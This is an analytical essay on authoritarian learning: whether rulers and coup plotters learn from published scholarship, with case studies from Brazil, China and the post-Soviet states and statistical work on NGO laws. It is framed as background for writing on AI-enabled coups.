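# Authoritarian learning: whether autocrats and coup plotters use published analysis, and what this predicts for writing on AI-enabled power grabs

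## What authoritarian learning is and what would count as using published analysis

In authoritarian learning, a regime adopts survival strategies because of what it concluded from its own or other governments' earlier successes and failures. A typical case is a president who tightens the law on public assembly after seeing street protests bring down a neighbouring government. The phrase goes back at least to Diamond, Tsuda and Youngsmith's *Authoritarian Learning* (2006), an article on the protests that had recently brought down several post-communist governments. Political scientists have since applied it to the Middle East and China.

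Published analysis means openly available writing on how regimes fall or survive. It includes scholars' statistics on which dictators fall, activists' manuals for overthrowing them, think tank reports on how democracies decay, and engineers' descriptions of tools that police forces can use. Rulers clearly learn from something, but it is harder to tell whether they, or the people plotting against them, learn from published analysis and whether it changes what they do.

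The question now matters for writing on AI-enabled coups, in which a small group seizes power by relying on advanced AI systems to do what human supporters used to do. Since the research organisation Forethought published a report on the subject in 2025, people who write about such coups in order to prevent them have had to guess who else reads their work and whether a would-be usurper would find anything in it that he could not get elsewhere.

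### What counts as learning

Stephen Hall and Ambrosio (2017) define authoritarian learning as a process in which authoritarian regimes "adopt survival strategies based upon prior successes and failures ...". This covers only lessons from abroad. In the *Introduction* to a 2023 book on Belarus, Moldova, Russia and Ukraine, Hall expands the definition to include lessons that a regime draws from its own country's past.

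Hall's example is Viktor Yanukovych, who failed to become president of Ukraine in 2004 and succeeded in 2010. Yanukovych thought that Leonid Kuchma, the outgoing president in 2004, had controlled state institutions too loosely and tolerated too many rival factions. So Yanukovych tightened control of those institutions and cut other factions off from resources. When mass protests broke out in 2013, the people he had shut out helped to depose him. This still counts as learning from the past under Hall's definition, which doesn't require the lesson to be right, and his was at least partly wrong.

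Authoritarian learning is hard to observe. Hall counts changes in beliefs, skills or procedures as learning, but concedes that beliefs are hard to investigate. That leaves changes in tactics, laws and institutions, which can have other causes. Hall criticizes earlier writers for assuming learning whenever several authoritarian states did much the same thing within a short time. Marc Lynch, introducing POMEPS's *Transnational Diffusion and Cooperation in the Middle East* (2016), a collection from a network of Middle East scholars, adds that many responses to protest are obvious to any competent politician. A government can decide to jail its opponents without learning the tactic from another. Regimes may also act alike because the same event hit them all at once (a shared shock), even if none of them was paying attention to the others.

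Conversely, a government that did nothing may still have learned something. Bank and Edel (2015), in *Authoritarian Regime Learning*, compared Algeria, Bahrain, Jordan and Syria during the 2011 uprisings and distinguished learning from policy change. They argue from the case of Bahrain that internal power structures, foreign pressure or a weak state can prevent a regime from acting on a lesson it has drawn.

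### The colour revolutions, the Arab Spring and coup-proofing

The colour revolutions were mass protests over rigged elections that removed governments in Georgia (2003), Ukraine (2004) and Kyrgyzstan (2005). Their forerunner was the fall of Slobodan Milošević in Serbia in 2000. The presidents of Georgia and Kyrgyzstan resigned and fled, respectively, while Ukraine's Supreme Court ordered a new vote, which the opposition won. *Structure and Example in Modular Political Phenomena* (Beissinger 2007) shows that each set of activists borrowed from the one before. Georgian activists met the Serbian youth movement Otpor in Belgrade in the spring of 2003, and within days of returning they founded a Georgian version that used Otpor's clenched-fist logo. Fourteen leaders of the Ukrainian youth movement Pora trained in Serbia. The protesters also used published analysis, taking their methods largely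 from the work of Gene Sharp, an American writer on nonviolent resistance whose manual circulated widely among them. Foreign money played a part too, including some $65 million that the United States government spent on promoting democracy in Ukraine in the years just before 2004. Other post-Soviet rulers were watching, and by 2007 most had taken countermeasures.

The Arab Spring was the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia in late 2010 and spread across the Arab world in 2011. Egyptians began protesting on 25 January 2011 and forced out Hosni Mubarak, and protesters in Bahrain, Yemen and Jordan then tried to reproduce the long occupation of Cairo's Tahrir Square. The heads of state of Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen all fell, as Bank (2015) recounts in *Comparative Area Studies and Middle East Politics after the Arab Uprisings*, and Syria fell into civil war. The rulers of Algeria, Jordan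 and Bahrain stayed in power. The protesters were clearly learning from one another. *Authoritarian Learning and Authoritarian Resilience* (2011) made the less familiar argument that learning among regime elites had also shaped the crackdowns. Rulers who faced protests later had the advantage of seeing what happened to the others.

Crowds are one danger to a ruler and his own officers are another. Coup-proofing is the set of measures he takes to make a seizure of power by soldiers or insiders harder. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, studied Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria and found the same elements in all three:

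- relatives, fellow tribesmen or members of the ruler's sect in the posts from which a coup could start
- an armed force parallel to the regular army, so that each can check the other (counterbalancing)
- several security agencies that watch the army and one another
- professional skill in the regular military
- enough money to pay for all this

Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad seized power there in November 1970 and was still ruling when Quinlivan wrote. Coup-proofing helps protect rulers like him, but it makes their armies fight less well than they could. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which draws on data for the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that sophisticated coup-proofing keeps rulers in office longer while the general risk of a coup stays high.

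### How a lesson reaches a ruler

Rulers can learn most directly from their own experience. In 2006, the Belarusian authorities let protesters put up a tent city in central Minsk, then had to use extensive force to remove it. In 2010, they did not let a crowd settle there.

An autocrat can also learn by watching his peers. According to research that POMEPS summarises, the Syrian government studied Muammar Gaddafi's defeat in Libya to avoid the same errors. Bank and Edel found that regimes look mainly to cases that are geographically close and politically similar.

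Hall thinks talking with peers matters more than watching them. *The Authoritarian International*, a short article on his book, describes a 2012 trip to Algiers by Nikolai Patrushev, head of Russia's Security Council, to meet his counterpart. On its website, the Council mentioned only a discussion of how the situation in the region might develop. Hall believes Patrushev went to find out how Algeria had contained its protests. That interpretation is reasonable, but much of the evidence that autocrats learn by talking with peers also rests on interpretation.

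Published analysis may also reach a ruler through hired advisers, such as consultants, lawyers, retired officers and public-relations firms. An adviser who has read the scholarship may pass on a finding without naming its source, and the ruler may then act on it without ever hearing of its author.

The last source is published texts that the ruler or his officials read for themselves. One of Hall's interviewees repeated a joke that 90 per cent of what to do is on Google, but much of what an official would find there is news reports and other countries' laws. Another interviewee told Hall that Russia's 2012 law on "foreign agents" was a harsher copy of an American statute. Although a statute is public, copying it is closer to watching a peer than to using analysis.

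The routes overlap, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a text. Most writing on coups and revolutions summarises events that rulers could see for themselves. In his foreword to Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État*, a how-to book of the 1960s, the political scientist S. E. Finer suggested that governments might use it to anticipate coups. Quinlivan discusses this possibility without settling it, but in his account the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria developed their methods by trial and error, adapting the tools that had first brought them to power.

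### Four levels of use

Suppose a political scientist publishes an article finding that protesters who hold a capital's central square for four nights usually win, because by then some police units have begun to refuse orders. A president in a country she has never visited is about to rig an election.

Awareness means that the regime knows a text exists or has read it, whether or not this affects what the regime does. For example, an aide puts a summary of an article in the president's morning folder, and the president glances at it and turns to something else.

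Suppose instead that he holds up the article on television as proof that foreigners are planning an uprising, then bans an election-monitoring group he had already tried to ban the year before. He is using the article as a pretext, and any article with a foreign author and the word "protest" in the title would have worked as well.

The use is instruction if the interior ministry takes a method from the article and applies it. For example, the ministry sends the article to police commanders and orders them to clear the square before the fourth night and to rotate units daily so that none has time to waver. When the protest comes, the commanders follow those orders.

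Decisive use also requires that, without the article, the police would have acted differently or the protest would have ended differently. The case for decisive use is strong if the ministry had planned to wait the crowd out and nobody inside had suggested anything else. It is weak if the commanders had seen a neighbouring government clear its own square on the second night, because they would probably have done the same without the article. The memo to the commanders could be identical in both cases. They differ in what the ministry would otherwise have done, which is seldom written down.

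The levels rank how much difference a text made. A government does not have to pass through each one, and can go from awareness to instruction without mentioning the text in public.

Outside observers can easily misread these traces as proof of decisive use. Suppose a historian finds the article in the president's library, a recording of the broadcast, and a report that police cleared the square on the third night. Taken separately, the library copy is evidence of awareness and the broadcast is evidence of pretext. The cleared square may not be evidence of use at all, because police were clearing squares long before anyone published on the subject.

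Public evidence is also more likely to show rulers using a text as a pretext than learning from it. A ruler who uses a text as a pretext wants everyone to know about it, while one who takes instruction from it has reasons to keep quiet. Hall found that the networks through which post-Soviet elites exchange methods are well hidden, because leaders do not want to spoil their image as aspiring democrats. Counting speeches that name a book will therefore overstate how much the book mattered to those who denounced it, and will miss anyone who used it without saying so.

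Scholars who study how democratic governments use research have faced the same difficulty, despite far better access. Carol Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, rejected the assumption that knowledge gets used merely because it exists. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) describes her typology as separating instrumental use, where officials apply research directly to a decision, from tactical use, where they cite it to support or attack a proposal. These correspond roughly to instruction and pretext. Her third category, conceptual use, in which research gradually changes how officials think about a problem, fits the four levels less neatly. An article that made a president more afraid of crowds than of generals might matter more than any borrowed tactic, but there would be little evidence of its influence.

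According to the same review, officials use research more often to justify an opinion they already hold than to change their minds, and they probably could not say accurately how they had used it even if asked. Researchers' own reports are no more reliable. Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001), in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, surveyed 1,229 Canadian social scientists about six stages of use, from passing results to practitioners up to application. A third said that their work at least sometimes reached the last stage, and 29 per cent said that theirs did not reach even the first. A third is high, but these researchers had the most reason to believe their work was applied and could see little of what happened after they handed over the results.

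How far these findings apply to dictatorships is uncertain. In a democracy, research has to get past committees, coalitions and rival experts before it affects a decision. The National Research Council notes that direct use is more likely where one person is free to act on the evidence, such as a doctor choosing a treatment. A dictator with a docile cabinet may have more of that freedom, but he may also have fewer people around him who dare to tell him what the research found.

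### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence covers all four levels. Theory and cross-national statistics can help establish whether regimes change course after another ruler falls, but not what anyone read. Interviews and official records reveal more about motive, but they depend on what officials choose to disclose. Trials, speeches and debates around new laws often name particular texts, but many of these citations are pretexts. Data on protest campaigns can show whether a published strategy began to fail more often, as it should have if regimes had learned to defeat it, though it could also fail for other reasons. Histories of coups and court files sometimes record what plotters studied or wrote down. Documentation is best where a government buys, builds or translates something, because patents, procurement notices, consultants' contracts, leaked reports and state translation programmes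 can link a text or technique to a specific office.

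## Theories of how rulers learn: the fate of other rulers against books

Political scientists have three main accounts of how rulers learn from the fall of other rulers, and each implies a different role for published analysis. If rulers weigh all the evidence they can get, good scholarship should change what they do. If a few dramatic events outweigh all other evidence, scholarship should seldom change their behavior. If lessons pass mainly between people who know each other, a text should matter only when somebody with access to the ruler passes it on.

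### Rational updating

In the simplest theory, a ruler estimates how likely he is to fall, revises the estimate as evidence comes in, and picks the policy whose benefits most outweigh its drawbacks. A single event should not change his estimate much. Suppose he knows of 100 past protest movements against regimes like his, of which 30 succeeded. If another then topples a neighbouring government, the success rate rises from 30 per cent to just under 31. He may have good reason to give that case extra weight, because his neighbour's regime resembled his own, but even if he counts it as ten cases, his estimate rises only to about 36 per cent.

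A ruler who reasoned like this would want scholarship. Coups and revolutions are rare, and nobody lives through many of them. A scholar can collect hundreds of cases, including failed movements that never made the foreign news, which a ruler could not learn about by watching his neighbours. If rulers reason this way, their policy should sometimes change after a strong finding appears, even in a year with few coups or revolutions, and a table of 100 cases should persuade them more than a gripping account of one.

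Under this theory, a rational ruler ignores analysis that repeats what he already knows. He also discounts authors who might want to mislead him, which could rule out much of what foreigners write about his regime. A strong reaction to a single neighbour's fall can also be rational if the uprising revealed that soldiers in such regimes are less loyal than everyone had believed.

### Mental shortcuts and the spread of revolutions

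Kurt Weyland, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks people facing these decisions seldom reason so carefully. *Making Waves* (2014), his book, explains the spread of revolutions by bounded rationality, meaning that people cope with complex and uncertain information by using mental shortcuts instead of processing all of it. His theory relies mainly on two shortcuts.

- The availability heuristic leads people to give too much weight to events that are vivid, striking and easy to call to mind, such as the collapse of a regime across the border.
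- The representativeness heuristic leads people to overrate similarity as a basis for judgment, so that they draw firm conclusions from a very small sample.

In the example above, availability would make the ruler forget the 70 movements that failed, and representativeness would make him treat the movement next door as a forecast for his own country.

Weyland tests the theory on three waves of challenges to established regimes, using documents from the time, eyewitness reports and, for the most recent wave, interviews with leading participants. Louis Philippe of France fell on 24 February 1848, and protests began in Baden on 27 February, in Vienna on 13 March and in Berlin on 18 March. Most of the 1848 risings achieved little, because the rulers of central and eastern Europe still commanded their armies. The Russian revolutions of 1917 set off a slower wave that achieved more. The South American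 transitions of the 1970s and 1980s, which followed Spain's move to democracy, were slower and more successful still. The table gives Weyland's averages. The Polity score is a standard rating from −10 for full autocracy to +10 for full democracy. Weyland uses it but warns that it has serious problems.

| Wave | Average delay after the triggering event | Average change in Polity score |
|---|---|---|
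| Europe, 1848 | about 0.1 years | about +1 |
| Europe, 1917–19 | about 1.3 years | about +4 |
| South America, 1970s–80s | about 5 years | about +11 |

The later waves spread more slowly despite better communications, which Weyland explains by the growth of mass parties and trade unions. In 1848 individuals and small groups decided whether to revolt, with little information and even less experience. By 1917 many workers followed party and union leaders, who thought it foolish to challenge a government in the middle of a war and held their followers back until Germany and Austria had lost it. By the 1970s opposition leaders in South America were studying Spain's negotiated transition, which was not dramatic enough to bring crowds into the streets elsewhere.

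The speed of the 1848 risings is better evidence that the rebels reasoned badly than their failure is, since a sensible gamble can also fail. People in Baden had three days to find out whether their ruler's soldiers would stay loyal, which is hardly enough time to deliberate. The later slowdown is more ambiguous, because a rational opposition with a strong party behind it might also choose to wait.

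### What rulers do with a frightening example

These cases mostly concern people who wanted to bring rulers down. *Crafting Counterrevolution* (Weyland 2016) is about the defenders of the old order in 1848. At the height of the upheaval, they concluded as rashly as the crowds that what had happened in Paris could happen almost anywhere. Later they drew on long experience and their habit of debating among themselves, adjusted their plans to conditions at home, and restored autocratic control step by step. This is an important limit on the theory, because the shortcuts seem to describe a ruler in the first weeks of a crisis better than one who has time and colleagues willing to argue with him. A ruler with that time and those colleagues could make use of a book.

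Elites can also overreact for years. In *Revolution and Reaction* (2019), Weyland examines the dictatorships that spread through South America after Fidel Castro took power in Cuba in 1959. He adds a third mechanism, loss aversion, the tendency to give more weight to a loss than to a gain of the same size. If losses count double, a ruler will refuse a reform that is equally likely to strengthen or weaken him unless the possible gain is at least twice the possible loss.

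Castro's victory made revolution look easy. Left-wing guerrillas across Latin America tried to repeat it, and Weyland's chapter *Diffusion Effects of the Cuban Revolution* describes the repression and pre-emptive reform that followed. Conservatives and many centrists also concluded that revolution was easy, and feared that their own countries would be next. Because they stood to lose so much, they supported or accepted military rule, even though it meant giving up their own liberties. Weyland lists sixteen military dictatorships in seven countries between 1962 and 1980. He calls this counterdiffusion because a left-wing revolution led to the spread of its opposite.

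Weyland argues that the generals were not learning rationally, because communism was quite unlikely to spread and the violence went far beyond any political need. The claim that communism was unlikely to spread relies on hindsight, and repression may be one reason later revolutions failed. Harsh measures can also be a rational response to a small risk of losing everything. The excess violence is harder to explain as rational, because killing opponents who no longer pose a threat does little to reduce the danger.

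If Weyland is right, an article published in a quiet year that reports a correlation should have almost no effect on rulers. They would probably become interested in analysis after an upheaval, prefer the story of one spectacular collapse to a table of 100 cases, and pay more attention to warnings than to advice on gaining support. Scholarship might then reach them when they are already frightened and looking for an explanation.

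### Personal contact and an American professor in Brazil

A third account holds that rulers learn mainly through personal contact. Hall, for example, argues that autocrats learn more by talking with their peers than by watching them. A foreign security chief usually has two advantages over a scholar. He can answer questions about how he cleared a square, including questions whose answers he would never put in print, and he shares his listener's interest in staying in power. If this account is right, a regime's personal contacts should predict what it adopts better than the quality of published work does.

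Brazil's military dictatorship provides an unusually well-documented test, because it gave a famous scholar, the Harvard political scientist Samuel Huntington, contacts that most authors lack. *Samuel P. Huntington, Brazilian 'Decompression' and Democracy* (Pereira 2021) uses Huntington's personal papers to compare what he recommended with what the regime did. Huntington's book *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968) had used the Brazilian coup of 1964 as an example of how soldiers who seize power to block a popular leader end up using more and more repression, whatever they intend. By the early 1970s, Brazil's generals recognised this problem too.

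The invitation came through a friend, the Brazilian academic Cândido Mendes, who in October 1972 arranged a meeting with the president's chief of staff, José Leitão de Abreu.

Leitão de Abreu commissioned a paper from Huntington on how an authoritarian system could relax its control, a process Brazilians came to call decompression. The paper circulated among officials in 1973 but was never published. Huntington urged the regime to build a dominant party, much like the one then ruling Mexico. He also advised it to settle the presidential succession first, then widen representation, and only then begin to restore civil and political rights.

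The regime did almost the reverse. It eased censorship in the mid-1970s and restored habeas corpus in national security cases on 1 January 1979. Later that year it changed the party system, choosing many parties over one dominant party, partly to split the opposition. Ernesto Geisel, president from 1974 to 1979, later said that the talks with Huntington had come to nothing. His adviser Golbery do Couto e Silva, who met Huntington in 1974, called the paper "pedestrian".

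Other scholars see more influence. *The Harvard Connection and the Politics of Decompression* stresses Huntington's role in developing the strategy of gradual change. Pereira replies that the generals hardly needed a professor's advice to move slowly and stay in control. Huntington encouraged the belief that he had mattered, and in 2002 he wrote to Mendes about their joint efforts to help Brazil towards democracy. Pereira's evidence suggests that the regime knew of Huntington's advice but did not follow it where it was distinctive. Personal contact got Huntington a hearing, but the generals still judged his plan by their own situation, and Geisel apparently remarked that a dominant party would make him look even more like a dictator.

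### Wang Qishan and Tocqueville

The best-known case of a modern autocratic leader recommending scholarship comes from China. Around 2012, officials there began buying *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), by the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville, in large numbers, reportedly because Wang Qishan, then a vice-premier, had told them to read it. Wang took charge of the Communist Party's anti-corruption body in November 2012. Tocqueville argued in the book that a bad government is in most danger when it begins to reform itself, because people find their remaining grievances harder to bear once they can imagine an end to them.

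In *De Tocqueville in Beijing*, Fewsmith traces the story to a social media post by the economist Hua Sheng. Hua wrote that his "old leader" had recommended the book and said that the Chinese people had not yet paid a high enough price for modernisation. The post did not name Wang, but readers assumed Hua meant him because Hua had once worked under him.

Later reports name Wang but disagree about when he recommended the book. Huang, in *Tocqueville's advice on French revolution captures Chinese leaders' attention*, writes that Wang began recommending it early in 2012, during the scandal that brought down the Chongqing party chief Bo Xilai, and made it required reading after his promotion in November. The commentator He Qinglian (2013), in *Tocqueville and China's political predicament*, mentions talk that Wang had recommended it some years earlier. The attribution to Wang looks sound, because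 Tang (2013), in *Books help turn a new page*, a feature in the state-run *China Daily*, found a large notice advertising the book as his recommendation in the bookshop of the Central Party School, which trains future leaders.

It is less clear that the book taught Wang anything. He had studied history at university and worked at a history institute. According to a second-hand report that Fewsmith cites, Wang told Chinese colleagues over lunch at Oxford in September 2011 that China had probably not yet suffered enough, and he cited Deng Xiaoping as his authority. The Tocqueville specialist Gannett (2013), in *舊制度與大革命*, writes that Wang reportedly talked at Oxford about reading the book. Gannett cites Fewsmith for this, but Fewsmith's account of the lunch does not mention it.

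The case therefore shows awareness of Tocqueville's book, and perhaps a mild form of pretext. Zhen Xiaoying, a former vice-president of the Central Institute of Socialism, told Tang that the books leaders recommend reflect what they already believe and lend theoretical support to their policies. It would count as instruction only if Wang had taken a method from Tocqueville and applied it, and the party did not adopt the obvious candidates, local self-government and free association. Gannett concludes that the leadership turned to the book but missed its lessons about liberty.

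Tocqueville's book is more likely to have influenced the anti-corruption campaign. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Why Are the Architects of China’s Anticorruption Campaign (Mis-)Reading Tocqueville?* argues that Wang's interest in the book reveals some of the thinking behind the campaign. But the party had pressing reasons to act anyway, including the Bo scandal and repeated protests over land deals that invited corruption. Nothing in the record suggests that the campaign would have looked different without Tocqueville, so the evidence that the book was decisive is very weak.

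The timing gives some support to Weyland. A complete Chinese translation had existed since 1991 (Zhao 2023, *Reading Tocqueville in China*), but the rush among officials came during a political crisis. The book's subject, one spectacular collapse, also fits his theory. Wang's choice of 1789 fits less well, because the Arab Spring had just supplied several fresher examples. The Washington Examiner's *Reading Tocqueville in Beijing* suggests that some Chinese felt they had exhausted the lessons of the Soviet collapse, which would mean they studied the fate of a peer first and then turned to the book.

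### How a text can matter indirectly

A text can give people words for a lesson they have already drawn from events. Tocqueville's paradox gave Chinese officials and bloggers a respectable way to discuss whether reform might destroy the system, but it didn't settle what they should do about it. Fewsmith found one blogger who inferred that reform would only hasten the end, another who blamed intellectuals for spreading dangerous ideas, and a third who recommended local self-government. Zhen thought the book supported both faster reform and caution. An author who supplies the terms for such a debate may influence it without being able to predict which side will benefit.

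A smaller example comes from Brazil. In a March 1974 telegram, the American embassy credited Huntington's visit with adding "decompression" to the local political vocabulary. Pereira measures influence by comparing advice with policy, which would miss this kind of effect.

Rulers can also learn from books through advisers who read them. Wang Huning, an academic who became an adviser to Jiang Zemin in the 1990s and kept his influence under Hu Jintao and Xi Jinping, recorded reading *The Old Regime* in notes he published in 1994. He also admired Huntington's *Political Order in Changing Societies*. Zhao believes that Wang misread Tocqueville and that his ideas contributed significantly to China's turn away from liberalisation. Wang's career makes this route plausible, but it is hard to say how much of his advice came from books. He was already known in the late 1980s for wanting a stronger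 central government, and he also spent six months observing the United States firsthand.

Advisers choose which analysis reaches a ruler, and an adviser who fears for his job has reason to pass on analysis that flatters the ruler's policy and leave out analysis that predicts the ruler's fall. In China, pressure to conform also shaped what officials read. Global Voices' *Tocqueville French Revolution Classic on China's Bestsellers List* (2012) quotes the historian Chong Ming as saying that many civil servants read Tocqueville just to follow their leaders' interests. Officials who read a book in order to agree with a leader are unlikely to tell him that he has misunderstood it.

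According to *Revolution and Reaction*, Weyland's book on Latin America, broad parties that argued internally came closer to simply weighing costs and benefits, while tight-knit organisations that demanded uniformity made distortions in judgement worse. If the same is true of a ruler's inner circle, a dictator surrounded by loyalists will be especially likely to overreact when a neighbouring ruler falls, and especially unlikely to hear about research that might have corrected him.

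## Cross-national statistics: telling learning apart from parallel responses to shared shocks

If five neighbouring governments restrict foreign funding for campaign groups within two years of a revolution in a sixth country, they may have copied one another or reacted separately to a shared shock. Hall criticised the habit of inferring learning only from similar acts close together in time, but it has lasted. *The common space of neo-authoritarianism in post-Soviet Eurasia* (2018) describes the "synchronic replication" of restrictive laws across the region. Just Security's *Distorted Laws on “Foreign Agents” Threaten Democracy* attributes the spread of such laws since 2012, to countries as far apart as Georgia and Nicaragua, to leaders learning from each other.

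Hug (2016), in *Sharing Worst Practice Executive Summary*, attributes the similarities among post-Soviet countries primarily to their domestic politics. Their ruling elites all want to stay dominant and worry about protest, weak economies and ageing leaders.

The two explanations can also both be true. Glasius, Schalk and de Lange (2020), in *Illiberal Norm Diffusion*, give the example of airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The attacks made governments everywhere tighten their rules, but diffusion helps to explain which rules they chose, because many took the details from countries that had acted sooner.

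### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, an early adopter passes a law against foreign-funded groups. Of 80 other autocracies, 40 have close ties to the early adopter and 40 do not. Over the next five years, 24 of the tied regimes and 16 of the untied ones pass the same law. The adoption rates are 60 and 40 per cent, so ties appear to raise the chance of adoption by half.

Now suppose 30 of the tied regimes faced strong protest in those years, but only 10 of the untied ones did. Regimes under strong protest adopt the law 70 per cent of the time and the others 30 per cent, whether or not they have ties.

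| | Tied regimes | Untied regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong protest | 21 of 30 adopt (70%) | 7 of 10 adopt (70%) |
| Weak or no protest | 3 of 10 adopt (30%) | 9 of 30 adopt (30%) |
| All | 24 of 40 adopt (60%) | 16 of 40 adopt (40%) |

The gap between tied and untied regimes disappears when the researcher compares regimes that faced the same level of protest. It arose because three times as many tied regimes as untied ones faced strong protest.

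This remedy depends on good data about protest. If the researcher's records miss half of the strong protests in each group, 25 tied and 35 untied regimes will appear calm. About 54 per cent of those tied regimes will have adopted the law, against 36 per cent of the untied ones, because more of the supposedly calm tied regimes were under pressure. The researcher would then report an effect of ties that does not exist. Autocrats censor news of protest, so this is a realistic problem.

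### Restrictions on NGOs in 96 countries

Glasius and colleagues faced this problem in a study of 96 countries from 1992 to 2016. They recorded eleven kinds of legal restriction on nongovernmental organisations (NGOs), such as burdensome registration or a ban on foreign funding. Most of their sources were reports by advocacy groups, so their data omit democracies that never restricted NGOs.

They tested two explanations. Governments might respond to threats, restricting NGOs after large protests in nearby countries, or to examples, restricting them after nearby governments had done so. Their method was spatial regression, which relates what a country does to what happened around it a year earlier. They defined a country's surroundings in two ways, as a region with a shared history and culture and as all countries whose borders lie within 950 kilometres. In the second version, the weight that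 country *i* gives to country *j* is

W<sub>ij</sub> = c<sub>ij</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> c<sub>ij</sub>

where c<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the two are within 950 kilometres and 0 otherwise. This amounts to a simple average. A country whose four neighbours have 0, 2, 3 and 3 restrictions gets a score of 2.

The regression also controlled for protest at home, strikes and riots in the region, growth in the number of NGOs, and whether the country was an autocracy. A separate term for each year removed the effect of anything that hit all countries at once, such as a worldwide financial crash.

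The results favoured the explanation that governments followed other governments' examples. When the average number of restrictions in a region rose by one, the expected number in a country a year later was twice as high if regions were defined by culture and 1.5 times as high if they were defined by distance. The size of protests in the region made no measurable difference. Strikes in nearby countries were associated with about a third more restrictions, but only on the distance measure. Growth in NGOs was associated with slightly fewer restrictions, which counts against the idea that governments were all reacting to a boom in NGOs.

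This counts against the view that autocrats tighten their laws because protests in neighbouring countries frighten them. But Glasius and colleagues measured the threat by attendance at each country's largest demonstration of the year, whereas Weyland's theory is about vivid regime collapses. Their measure gives more weight to a huge march that achieved nothing than to a smaller one that toppled a president.

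The evidence for copying is also incomplete. The yearly terms cannot control for shocks confined to one region, such as a local war. The regression also counts all restrictions in force, not just new ones, and has no separate term for each country. Part of the correlation could therefore come from long-standing similarities between neighbours, such as a shared colonial legal code.

A second test avoids some of this by looking only at new adoptions. Survival analysis, also called event-history analysis, follows each country until it adopts a particular measure and estimates what speeds up adoption. For special registration rules on foreign-funded NGOs, the rate of adoption was about 14 times as high when all countries in the region had such a rule as when none did. No region changes that much in a year, and going from none to a quarter of the region would not quite double the rate.

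The results for the other two measures depended on the definition of a neighbour. One estimate was a 131-fold increase, based on just 19 adoptions and with a standard error more than twice as large as the estimate. These models also lack the yearly terms, so a worldwide rise in such laws could look like copying from neighbours. The evidence that governments restrict NGOs more when their neighbours do is fairly good, but the statistical evidence that they pick the same measures is weaker.

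### Crises that strike neighbours together

Shocks often hit neighbouring autocracies together. In *A Two-Step Theory and Test of Democratic Waves*, Houle, Kayser and Xiang (2014) examined why countries become democratic in clusters, using data on 125 autocracies from 1875 to 2004. An autocracy had an 8 per cent chance of being in a growth crisis when none of its neighbours was in one, 41 per cent when some were and 68 per cent when all were. For droughts, the chance rose from 8 to 72 per cent. Neighbours sell similar goods, borrow from the same lenders and have similar weather, so their regimes can run out of money at the same time without learning from one another.

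Latin America had twelve transitions to democracy between 1979 and 1986. Houle and colleagues attribute them mainly to a shared debt crisis, after American interest rates rose and several governments could no longer refinance their loans. The dictators had less money to pay off supporters and fund the police.

Houle and colleagues also criticise how earlier studies measured diffusion. Most tested whether countries with democratic neighbours were more likely to democratise, no matter when those neighbours had done so. By that standard, Mexico's transition in 2000 would count as having spread from the United States, which had democratised some two centuries earlier. When Houle and colleagues looked at recent changes among neighbours instead, the effect was only weakly significant over one or two years and insignificant over three. But the estimate for changes over one year (0.65) was no smaller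 than the estimate using the older measure (0.50), though it was much less certain. Their result therefore shows that the evidence for diffusion was weaker than people thought, not that diffusion did not happen.

They then split each transition into two steps. Poor economic growth made an autocracy more likely to collapse, while democratic neighbours made no clear difference. After a collapse, however, a country with many democratic neighbours was more likely to become a democracy than to get a new dictator. Because political turmoil can damage an economy, they repeated the test using only the changes in growth predicted by rainfall, which regimes don't control, and found the same pattern. The published version, *Diffusion or Confusion?* (2016), adds international political shocks to the economic ones. A later article, *The Two-step Model of Clustered Democratization*, cites research by Brancati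 and Lucardi that found no empirical evidence that pro-democracy protests spread from country to country.

These findings are about whether regimes fall, so they provide little direct evidence about whether rulers learn. Houle and colleagues point out that when a revolution succeeds in a neighbouring country, protesters see how to bring down a ruler and other rulers see what the fallen one did wrong. If these two effects cancel out, a neighbour's fall will have an average effect close to zero on whether other regimes fall, even though both groups learned from it.

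### Regimes with ties and regimes without

Another approach is to compare regimes that faced the same shock but had contact with different governments. If every government in a region saw the same uprising, but only those in regular contact with an early adopter of a law passed the same law, the uprising cannot be the whole explanation.

In *Stabilizing Authoritarian Rule* (2022), Cottiero and Haggard tested a version of this across countries, using membership in regional organisations dominated by autocracies. Hall compares four countries. Belarus and Russia belong to most of the post-Soviet organisations, where officials meet regularly and train together, including in methods for dealing with protesters. Moldova and Ukraine stayed out of many of them, and their leaders were less successful at consolidating power. Hall thinks the lack of opportunities to learn probably contributed.

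Learning may have made the difference, but Hall's own account offers another explanation. In Belarus and Russia, one leader sits at the top of a single patronage network, while in Moldova and Ukraine rival networks compete. A would-be autocrat in Ukraine would have struggled even with excellent lessons from Belarus. Regimes also choose which organisations to join, and those already determined to stay in power may be keener to join one made up of autocracies. Membership can bring loans and diplomatic backing as well as advice, so an advantage for members could come from any of these.

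Comparing places inside one country removes some of these differences. Lankina et al. (2016) did this with Russia's regions, looking at trade with autocracies and aid from the European Union. The regions shared a president and the same national crises, though a region's trade still depends on its location and what it produces.

### Sequence and timing

Dates can rule out some routes of copying, because a copy cannot come before its original, but they can also mislead. Glasius and colleagues conclude that Yemen's 2001 law on NGOs was copied from an Egyptian law that was not in force at the time. Egypt's parliament had approved that law in 1999, but a court struck it down on procedural grounds. Egypt adopted an almost identical law in 2002, with the same five-step procedure as Yemen's for approving the activities of foreign organisations. A dataset of laws in force would list Yemen's law first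 and wrongly suggest that Egypt copied Yemen.

The time between an original law and its copies also varies widely. Provisions in a Bahraini law of 1989 appeared in Oman in 2000, Qatar in 2004, Dubai in 2006 and the United Arab Emirates in 2008. Regressions that test for an effect after one year will miss much of a chain like this.

Kyrgyzstan shows that the availability of a text to copy explains little by itself. The Moscow Times reported in July 2014 that a Kyrgyz bill on foreign-funded NGOs was nearly identical to Russia's law. Yet *Cutting Civil Society's Lifeline* (Pousadela 2025), a report for the civil society alliance CIVICUS, dates the wave of such laws in Central Asia and the Caucasus to 2022–24. Kyrgyz politicians had the wording years earlier, so something else, most likely domestic politics, must have determined when they could use it.

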